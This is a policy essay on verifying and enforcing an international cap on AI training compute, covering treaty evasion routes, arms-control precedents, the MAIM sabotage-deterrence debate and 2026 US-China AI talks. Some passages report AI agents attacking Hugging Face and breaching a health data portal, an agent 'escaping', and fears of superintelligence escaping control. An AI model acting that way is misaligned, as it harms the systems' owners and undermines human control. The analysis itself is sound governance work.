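To find violations that satellites can't detect, governments could reward and protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider these the methods closest to being ready because they have precedents and need no new technology. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is then about 99% if 500 people know, 63% if 100 know and 5% if five know.

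A government would choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the real chances could be far lower. A state can gather intelligence without the other side's consent, but it may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing its sources, and they may suspect it of inventing the violation. As methods improve, secret projects will need fewer people and fewer chips, which will make both kinds of evidence scarcer.

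### Training that does not look like one large run

A compute cap is easiest to apply to pre-training done at a single site. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks can take up most of the computation. The model runs during these attempts as it does in ordinary use, so a sensor may classify the training as inference. None of the descriptions of the three prototypes lists reinforcement learning among the types of training tested, so their high detection rates may not apply to it.

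Deciding which computation counts towards the cap is also difficult, because a company could save the answers its model gives to ordinary customers and train on them later. Counting the computation used to produce those answers could put a popular service over the cap even if the company trained nothing, while exempting it could let a developer disguise the generation of training data as customer service. Inspectors would need to trace where the data went, which requires much closer access than measuring power use.

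Developers can also divide training among many sites. Rahman simulated training on clusters connected by ordinary internet links, each small enough to escape the draft's 16-chip limit. In the simulation, training passed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP well within two years. However, the simulation extrapolates a long way, because much of its data comes from far smaller experiments. The largest published run using such methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the cap.

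Splitting a run across several sites wastes computation, so a developer needs more chips in total than it would at one site. This makes chip registries a strong defence, and they work best against very large runs because the waste grows with the number of sites. Rahman also recommends whistleblower programmes and a registration rule based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

A training cap does not restrict the use of finished models, even for AI research. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small installations running such models could together rival a frontier installation, even if each was too small to attract attention. If training and running a model become harder to tell apart, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says they may, inspectors will have to rely more on knowing who has the chips and less on how they are used.

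### What could be checked now

**Readiness of the tools, by step**

| Step | Could begin now | Needs years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Inspectors and records at the few factories that matter | A nearly complete register of chips already sold |
| Locate them | Declarations, visits, timing checks on chips that support them | Timing checks that rival states trust, on most of the world's chips |
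| Establish what they run | Permanent inspectors; switching chips off | Sensors across whole data centres, network taps, secure clusters for reruns, tamper-proof chips |
| Find undeclared chips | Satellites for the largest sites; whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | A reliable way to find sites of 1,000 chips or fewer, if one is possible |

Baker and colleagues believe that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking compliance, so that verification would not depend on any one of them. They expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their report also concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would be much easier to detect than the draft treaty's clusters of just over 16 chips.

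Whether governments can verify a cap today therefore depends on how high they set it. A hidden site of 10,000 chips, near the smallest size that satellites reliably find, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, 10²⁶ in 289 days, and 10²⁷, the ceiling that Aguirre proposes, in almost eight years. Governments could police a cap of 10²⁷ largely with satellites, factory records and inspectors, unless a state hid a site several times larger. They could not yet police a cap of 10²⁴ with the same confidence, though MIRI has good reasons for wanting a limit that low.

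A higher cap would also become harder to verify over time. The same hidden site would now need eight years to match the capability of today's 10²⁷ run, but if efficiency improves threefold a year, a run started there in two years could do so in about 11 months. Governments that might want such an agreement later would gain most by registering new chips now, since every unrecorded chip adds to the number inspectors would have to find. They could also test the sensors in volunteer companies' data centres, where a false alarm would not cause an international dispute.

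## What could be done about a breach

Detecting violations achieves little unless other governments can stop or deter them. States have faced this problem under earlier arms agreements, with mixed results.

### Three earlier agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Inspectors would have had little to count anyway, because a few vials can start a weapons programme and the same equipment makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President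 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Nobody punished Russia, and its agreement with the United States and Britain to allow visits to each other's sites broke down within a few years.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned something much easier to count, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. For thirteen years, until 2001, inspectors could visit former missile sites and monitor factory gates. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors at the gates could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. According to American intelligence, Russia began developing a banned cruise missile a few years after the inspections ended and tried to disguise its range in tests. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014, and Russia denied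 it. After five years of fruitless diplomacy the United States left the treaty, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. The main remedy for the breach was to abandon the agreement, which left both countries free to build the missiles.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the amounts. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images pointed to hidden waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left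 the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

Punishment did not make the violator comply in any of these cases. The most effective response was the 1994 deal, which gained eight years by offering something in exchange. The NPT has nevertheless done better than the North Korean case suggests. According to the notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft, the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining.

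A treaty on AI could copy much of the NPT, because AI chips, like plutonium, come from a few plants and inspectors can count them. MIRI's restrictions on research are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, since a small group with ordinary equipment could break them. But a breach involving AI would differ from all three cases. A state that surrenders its chips, unlike one that surrenders a missile, can keep a copy of the model it trained on them. Other countries would also have less time to respond. Fourteen years passed between the agency's discovery and North Korea's first test, while a large hidden cluster could finish a banned training run in days or months. Other countries have been able to tolerate a North Korean bomb because their own weapons deter its use, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, they could not tolerate even one.

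Cheating is less likely than it is with nuclear weapons. A bomb is useful to the state that builds it, but a leader who expected a superintelligence to escape control would have no reason to build one in secret. The leaders most likely to cheat are those who doubt the danger, and they are also the least likely to accept that others may use force to prevent it.

### From a complaint to an attack

If a company broke the rules in MIRI's draft, its own government would have to stop it. The draft's international procedure is for cases where a government is the suspect or fails to act.

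**Responses to a suspected breach in MIRI's draft**

| Step | What happens | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The suspected member acknowledges the complaint and explains itself | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors whom both sides have approved visit the site | Access within 24 hours of the council's call; at most 20 inspections a year in any country |
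| Ruling | The Executive Council requires more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or calls for sanctions | No deadline |
| Outside pressure | Members restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the Security Council | Comes before force, except in emergencies |
| "Protective Actions" | Members sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware | Last resort; must end when the threat does |

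The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days and think even that may be too long. A member with credible information can request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, and other members may watch the site and search departing vehicles until the inspectors get in.

The procedure would work best against smaller states. The United States and China could each use its council veto to block an inspection or a ruling against itself. As a last step, the draft lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without a vote, which avoids the veto. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and an attacker with a seat could then block any finding against it. A dispute between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could therefore stall after the complaint, leaving them to choose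 between bargaining, their own sanctions and force. In the website version, a majority of the fifteen council members could find against either power, but they would still need someone willing to confront it.

Sanctions fit AI fairly well because members could refuse to sell chips to the offender. Chips normally last only a few years, so a country that couldn't replace them would gradually lose the ability to train large models. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centres or using their models online. But the country's existing chips would keep working long enough to complete a training run of several months. Sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme helped produce the 2015 agreement that limited it, nine years after the Security Council first imposed them.

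A quicker response would be to build the penalty into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running, so the others could shut down an offender's chips by withholding approval. This would not work on older chips without such locks. Countries could also place important data centres on a third country's territory, where the host could confiscate them. Either arrangement would avoid an attack, but it would also let a rival disable much of a country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute.

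The draft could also give members more time to respond by having countries destroy their AI chips and close the factories in advance. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state starting again might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe inspectors can monitor the chips. The second reason is weaker if members can expect little warning from inspectors.

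### Why the draft mentions force

Many treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it in their draft because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what a violator risks. They particularly want to deter leaders who believe a hastily built superintelligence would benefit them, since warnings about the danger would not stop such leaders. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that states which understood the threat might attack anyway, so the draft is meant to prevent war by giving them alternatives.

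Because the draft mentions force, it can also restrict its use. An attacker must publish its purpose, targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must try to spare civilians, and it may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they are poor evidence that force keeps an inspection system working. Inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years, and Iran suspended cooperation with the atomic energy agency within weeks of the 2025 strikes. In 2003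 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. "Credible evidence" that a country "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence could be just as mistaken.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, so members would be accepting a much broader right than Article 51 describes. Countries outside the treaty would not have accepted that broader right, and nothing in the treaty would stop them or their allies from retaliating.

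### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that states would deter one another even without a treaty. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, so it would not need the ability to retaliate after an attack.

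The argument is that the first country to control superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust it to refrain, so they would risk conflict to stop it. The leading country would then hold back rather than fight. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that superintelligence projects are easy targets. Frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most developers' security is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

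In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether a lead in AI would let one country dominate the others. Progress might stay gradual, a rival might steal the leading model's weights, and a country might protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If neither government expects an overwhelming lead, neither has much reason to sabotage the other, so mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on both taking superintelligence seriously before anyone has built it.

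In the first of the illustrative payoff tables near the start, a developer gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if both developers slow down. Suppose its rival slows down but attacks any racing project, the attack succeeds with probability *s*, and a successful attack leaves the racer with 1. Racing is then worth 4(1 − *s*) + *s* = 4 − 3*s* on average. This is less than 3 when *s* is above one third, so even unreliable sabotage would deter racing. But if winning means dominating the world and is worth 20, sabotage must succeed more than 89% of the time to deter it. The belief that the winner will dominate the world therefore makes rivals willing to attack, but also makes the racer harder to deter.

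A further problem is that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this point in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a successful attack leaves the racer with 3, the same as slowing down, racing is worth 4 − *s*, which never falls below 3. Sabotage deters only if the country also loses something more, such as the billions it has spent, or faces a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country determined to race, because the country would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. These effects would slow the race but not end it.

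### Would rivals see the project in time?

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and it may attack a harmless one by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates both dangers. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether the work inside is about to produce a breakthrough. Wildeford and Delaney add that even an open project may have abilities a foreign government can't assess.

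Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that represents only its author's views, calls this circular. A state has to see that a rival has crossed the line before it can credibly threaten to respond, but it would get the inspections needed to see this only after the threat had worked. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, though the rival might see that as blackmail.

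Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They are right, but this doesn't make the threat more reliable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because states could deliberately improve both their view of rival projects and their ability to sabotage them. They would have a lot to improve, since even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less to work with.

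### Would sabotage work?

The MIRI essay predicts that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of a developer's chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. In the war games the author took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. Both slowed down but kept going, though the author admits the sample is small.

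Physical attacks could do more damage, but developers could rebuild, or move the work to data centres that survived. Spreading the work out in advance would make them less vulnerable, but it would also waste computing power and so slow down a country trying to stay ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this trade-off, which should hold best for the leading projects because they need the most chips. A country content to follow a few years later, with more efficient methods and smaller sites, would be much harder to stop. Destroying chips also leaves copies of the weights intact, so an attack after training has finished might come too late.

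### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He expects that stage to last months before it produces a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and act. The MIRI essay argues that this is too late, because the process might move faster and a mistake would leave no time for a second attempt. It also warns of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack.

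Recent events support that warning. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding gradually, so no single day would have been an obvious trigger for government action. No developer has yet reported doing research without people, so the line has not been crossed, but a government that waited until people were no longer involved could act too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a blackout is sudden and obvious, unlike gradual progress inside a laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that governments could use continuing talks to clarify what they will not tolerate, and agree on earlier lines once they have better ways to verify compliance.

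The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe much more easily. MIRI's draft treaty does roughly this. An earlier line would give more warning but would also stop AI work that might have been harmless.

### Could the two sides contain the escalation?

Under the proposal, states would begin with covert sabotage and move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, only if a rival kept going. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Governments would also talk to each other about their limits and build data centres far from cities.

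Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would dare to begin such attacks. They point to the same American policy on cyberattacks that Hendrycks and Khoja cite in favour of vague lines. If the risk of a nuclear response protects the power grid, it might protect American data centres too. China's leaders could prefer the possibility of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would not believe China's threat to attack, and it would not deter them.

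MAIM could also fail because one side never accepted the idea. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the system works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Most governments now regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. A leader with that view would see even limited sabotage as unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear powers had the example of Hiroshima to learn from, and MAIM is meant to work before there is a comparable example.

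Researchers at RAND have proposed less threatening ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption, so that a rival would gain less from an attack. That resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs the projects to stay vulnerable. A country that followed the RAND advice would be safer from a mistaken attack, but harder to stop if it tried to build superintelligence.

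### Does the threat help or hinder a treaty?

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to an agreement. Wary governments won't stop development voluntarily unless they can detect and block a violation, and they won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could be that reason, because a country could use inspections to show that it wasn't building anything worth attacking. Those who proposed MAIM hope it would hold for some years, until states had something more stable.

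Deterrence of this kind might not last. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms will eventually end it. The paper also warns that countries competing under such a system would want AI that strongly favours its owner and monitors rivals, and that this could encourage the power-seeking behaviour people fear from superintelligence.

The threat could also make a treaty harder to negotiate. MIRI's draft requires each country to hand over a register of its large chip clusters and their locations. A government that expected sabotage would see this register as a list of targets, and might hide or fortify its data centres before talks began. Wildeford and Delaney also foresee a political obstacle, since opponents could accuse an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat of giving in to blackmail.

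If governments threaten sabotage before asking for openness, they give each other reasons to hide. If they first exchange registers and promise not to attack declared sites that pass inspection, openness protects a country and the threat of sabotage falls mainly on sites it has concealed. MIRI's draft comes close by reserving force for cases where there is credible evidence of a violation, but it doesn't explicitly promise that compliant sites will be safe. Negotiators could add that promise without giving up much, and it would give a suspicious government a practical reason to declare its chips.

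## The United States and China

No agreement could cover the whole frontier without the United States and China. One reason American developers and officials give for not slowing down is the fear that China would carry on alone. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk regularly about the risks of AI, but did not agree to limit AI.

### The September agreement

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts of the results that each government published. According to both, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it the China-U.S.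 AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November".

The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording could matter later because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Negotiators who wanted to restrict superintelligence in the usual sense would have to define it from scratch.

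The accounts also differ on when the dialogue began. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, officials held the first session during trade talks in the United States just before the visit. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that American officials described the November talks as the first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* places the dialogue under the same trade mechanism. The dialogue therefore has senior officials who meet often, but it is also exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

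Officials have not said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

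The attack on Hugging Face shows why companies must report incidents to their own governments before a hotline between the United States and China can work. For four days after the attack became public, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, so it could not have warned the American government. California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports would also be too slow for a hotline. Governments may withhold the most useful details, because an explanation of how an agent escaped could teach the other side how to break in.

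Even a working channel would be a smaller step than the first steps on MIRI's gradual route to a treaty, which include notifying each other of large training runs. It would help a later limit mainly by testing whether each government is candid. If one government reported an embarrassing incident that the other had not yet discovered, its later declarations about chips would be easier to believe.

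### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier said that they might also discuss how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. A week later the exchange was still due, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

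Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange before the end of the month, or whether the governments counted the presidents' conversation as that exchange.

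The summit produced two announcements, both from the American side. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump did not describe the guardrails or say when the two countries would negotiate them.

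The military understanding extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers far more kinds of action but is vaguer. Nobody has defined a "major" action, and an officer who approves a machine's choice in two seconds is arguably involved in it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit what developers can build.

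Neither government has said that the two are discussing any limit on AI development. Their September accounts mention only views and incidents, and the programme Bessent set out in November came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump's guardrails could in principle include a limit, but he has given no sign that he intends one.

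### Washington wants safety without losing speed

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He had moved a little by November, when he told Fox News after Shenzhen that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). That condition probably rules out a long pause, since investors have priced the leading AI companies for rapid growth and would mark them down if it stopped.

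Since September, technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed building data centres without restriction. Either might explain his change of tone, but he still insists that "whoever wins SI wins".

Seth (2026) reported Bessent's view in June under the headline *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In November Bessent argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But American leadership does not protect anyone from accidents at the leading companies. He attributed any AI-based attack "that you see" to those Chinese models, which is wrong about at least one prominent case, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.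 Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

The administration's open division is over whether to sell American chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. Both want the United States to stay ahead, and there is little sign so far that either faction will argue for a slowdown.

Views in Congress vary more. Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Casar and Ansari have called for a halt to data centres, a pause or a ban, whereas Obernolte and Trahan want audits and disclosure. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and skill in the armed forces' use of AI, which would put part of the Shenzhen understanding into American law. Neither has passed. The Republicans' losses in the midterms may bring more hearings and investigations, but Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a research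 institute, told VOA that Trump's own preferences would still influence policy towards China. He could sign an agreement with Beijing that few in his party had asked for, or drop one just as easily.

### Beijing wants human control and a role for the United Nations

Xi told Trump at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". This is a stronger public statement about the danger than Trump usually makes, but it is not a promise to go slowly, because a government that believes it can keep AI under control has no reason to stop building it.

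China's international proposals take the same approach. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for testing according to risk and an equal voice for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Neither plan would cap training or capability. Both would give China influence over the rules and win it friends among countries that fear being left behind, and those benefits alone could explain the proposals. Still, an organisation with many members and technical staff could later take on inspections.

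China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and keep forbidden political content out of the answers. The rules exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so a Chinese company can train a very capable model and use it internally without having to follow them, much as a company can under the EU AI Act.

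But Beijing does not need such rules to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could probably enforce a training limit on Chinese developers faster than Washington could on American ones, though outsiders would find Chinese enforcement much harder to confirm.

Some of China's most senior computer scientists favour firmer limits than their government has proposed. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of computer science's top prize, like Hinton and Bengio, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to draw up red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both men later signed the Statement on Superintelligence. This shows that a Chinese scientist can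 take this position publicly and remain prominent, but it isn't evidence that the leadership agrees.

### Would American restraint hand China the lead?

People who warn that China would benefit if American developers paused usually claim that it is racing to superintelligence, that it could overtake them during the pause, and that it would never accept a limit that others could verify. The evidence for each claim is different.

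Some Chinese companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder named AGI as his goal in 2024, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to artificial superintelligence. The government's published plans have a more practical emphasis. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 concentrates on industry, science and public services, and aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of the economy and society by 2027. The plan gives no sign of a national project to reach superintelligence first, though it does not rule out a secret one.

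Whether China wants superintelligence or only good agents for its factories and armed forces matters a great deal if American companies stop, but less while they keep going. A country that only wants good agents will follow the frontier, and so reach any dangerous ability some months after the leader. If the Americans stopped, it would have to decide whether to go past them, at the full cost and risk of being first. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief alone could keep China going even if the Americans stopped.

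Whether China could overtake the United States depends on how far behind it is. Of the figures given earlier, Amodei's upper range of six to twelve months and Scher and colleagues' six months are estimates. Epoch AI's four months is measured, but it compares the benchmark scores of open and closed models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. It leaves out any models that Chinese companies have not released, which could make the real gap smaller, and the unreleased American models that METR has seen at Anthropic, which could make it larger.

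All three figures are for Chinese developers that are following American ones. They can learn from what American models do, and sometimes train on their answers. If American developers stopped, that help would eventually end. The table shows how long a Chinese developer would take to catch up at different assumed paces. The last column uses a 20% slowdown, which is probably about the most that a 60-day waiting period would cause at present.

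**Months until a Chinese developer draws level**

| American lead at the start | Americans stop; China keeps its pace | Americans stop; China falls to half its pace | Americans slow by 20%; China keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 60 |

So the warning is reasonable about a long American pause but weak about pacing, because a six-week delay or a 60-day wait would not by itself lose the lead, even on the smallest estimate. The table also shows a problem with Amodei's plan. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, but he will not give up more than the American lead, which he puts at a year or less. Unless the lead grows, he can get most of that time only if China slows down too.

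Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, which would take a lot of computing power. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, though he has an interest in presenting American controls as a success. If he is right, a Chinese developer might catch up with American developers during a pause and then advance slowly. It could advance faster with better algorithms, smuggled chips or AI that does its own research.

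The third claim, that China would refuse a verified limit, has the least evidence because nobody has offered China one. Beijing has accepted the dialogue and the incident channel, and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. But China's regulators have questioned Nvidia about hidden features in its chips, so they would closely scrutinize any device that sent information to foreigners.

A country that is behind will not readily agree to freeze its position, as nuclear arms control illustrates. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to a dialogue on reducing the risk. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) rejects three-way arms negotiations as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries.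 The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so this is probably close to the official view.

The same reasoning would make some AI limits much more acceptable to Beijing than others. A freeze on the number of chips each country owns would lock in the American advantage. A ceiling on capability, or on the FLOP in one training run, would stop the leader first and let China catch up, so Washington would like it less. To get Chinese agreement, an American negotiator would probably have to give up some of the lead, which Bessent and Trump say they will not do.

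### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's H200 is now the most powerful chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

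An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H200s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 29 days. Licensed sales on that scale would let a Chinese developer train well above the draft treaty's cap, so the number of chips licensed matters as well as their type.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks the two fit together because a shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers further behind, which gives American companies more time to spend on safety before they have to worry about being overtaken. He also welcomed the incident channel.

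The opposing argument is that Beijing has little reason to help manage a risk while Washington uses the same technology to hold China back. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its advantage. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, called on Washington to take concrete steps to undo the friction (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Both men were speaking to a party newspaper, so their comments are better evidence of how Beijing presents the dispute than of what it would do if the controls were lifted.

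Beijing's actions in November suggest that the controls have not ended cooperation. Days after the new rules, Xi broke with nearly five decades of custom to welcome Trump at the airport, and he asked for more coordination on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets the warmth as an attempt to prevent further controls, which would mean the threat of restrictions gave China a reason to stay friendly. But China's Commerce Ministry had also threatened countermeasures that week, and a friendly summit is a much smaller concession than opening data centres to inspectors.

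In the second illustrative payoff table, slowing down required one-half confidence in a rival's restraint without a lead, but only one-third with one. Suppose that without export controls, Washington would see a 45% chance that Beijing slows down, and so would race. If controls secure the lead and reduce that chance only to 40%, slowing down becomes Washington's better choice, as Amodei would expect. If they reduce it to 30%, Washington still races and the controls have not helped. Nobody has measured how much export controls change China's willingness to slow down, so this disagreement is unsettled.

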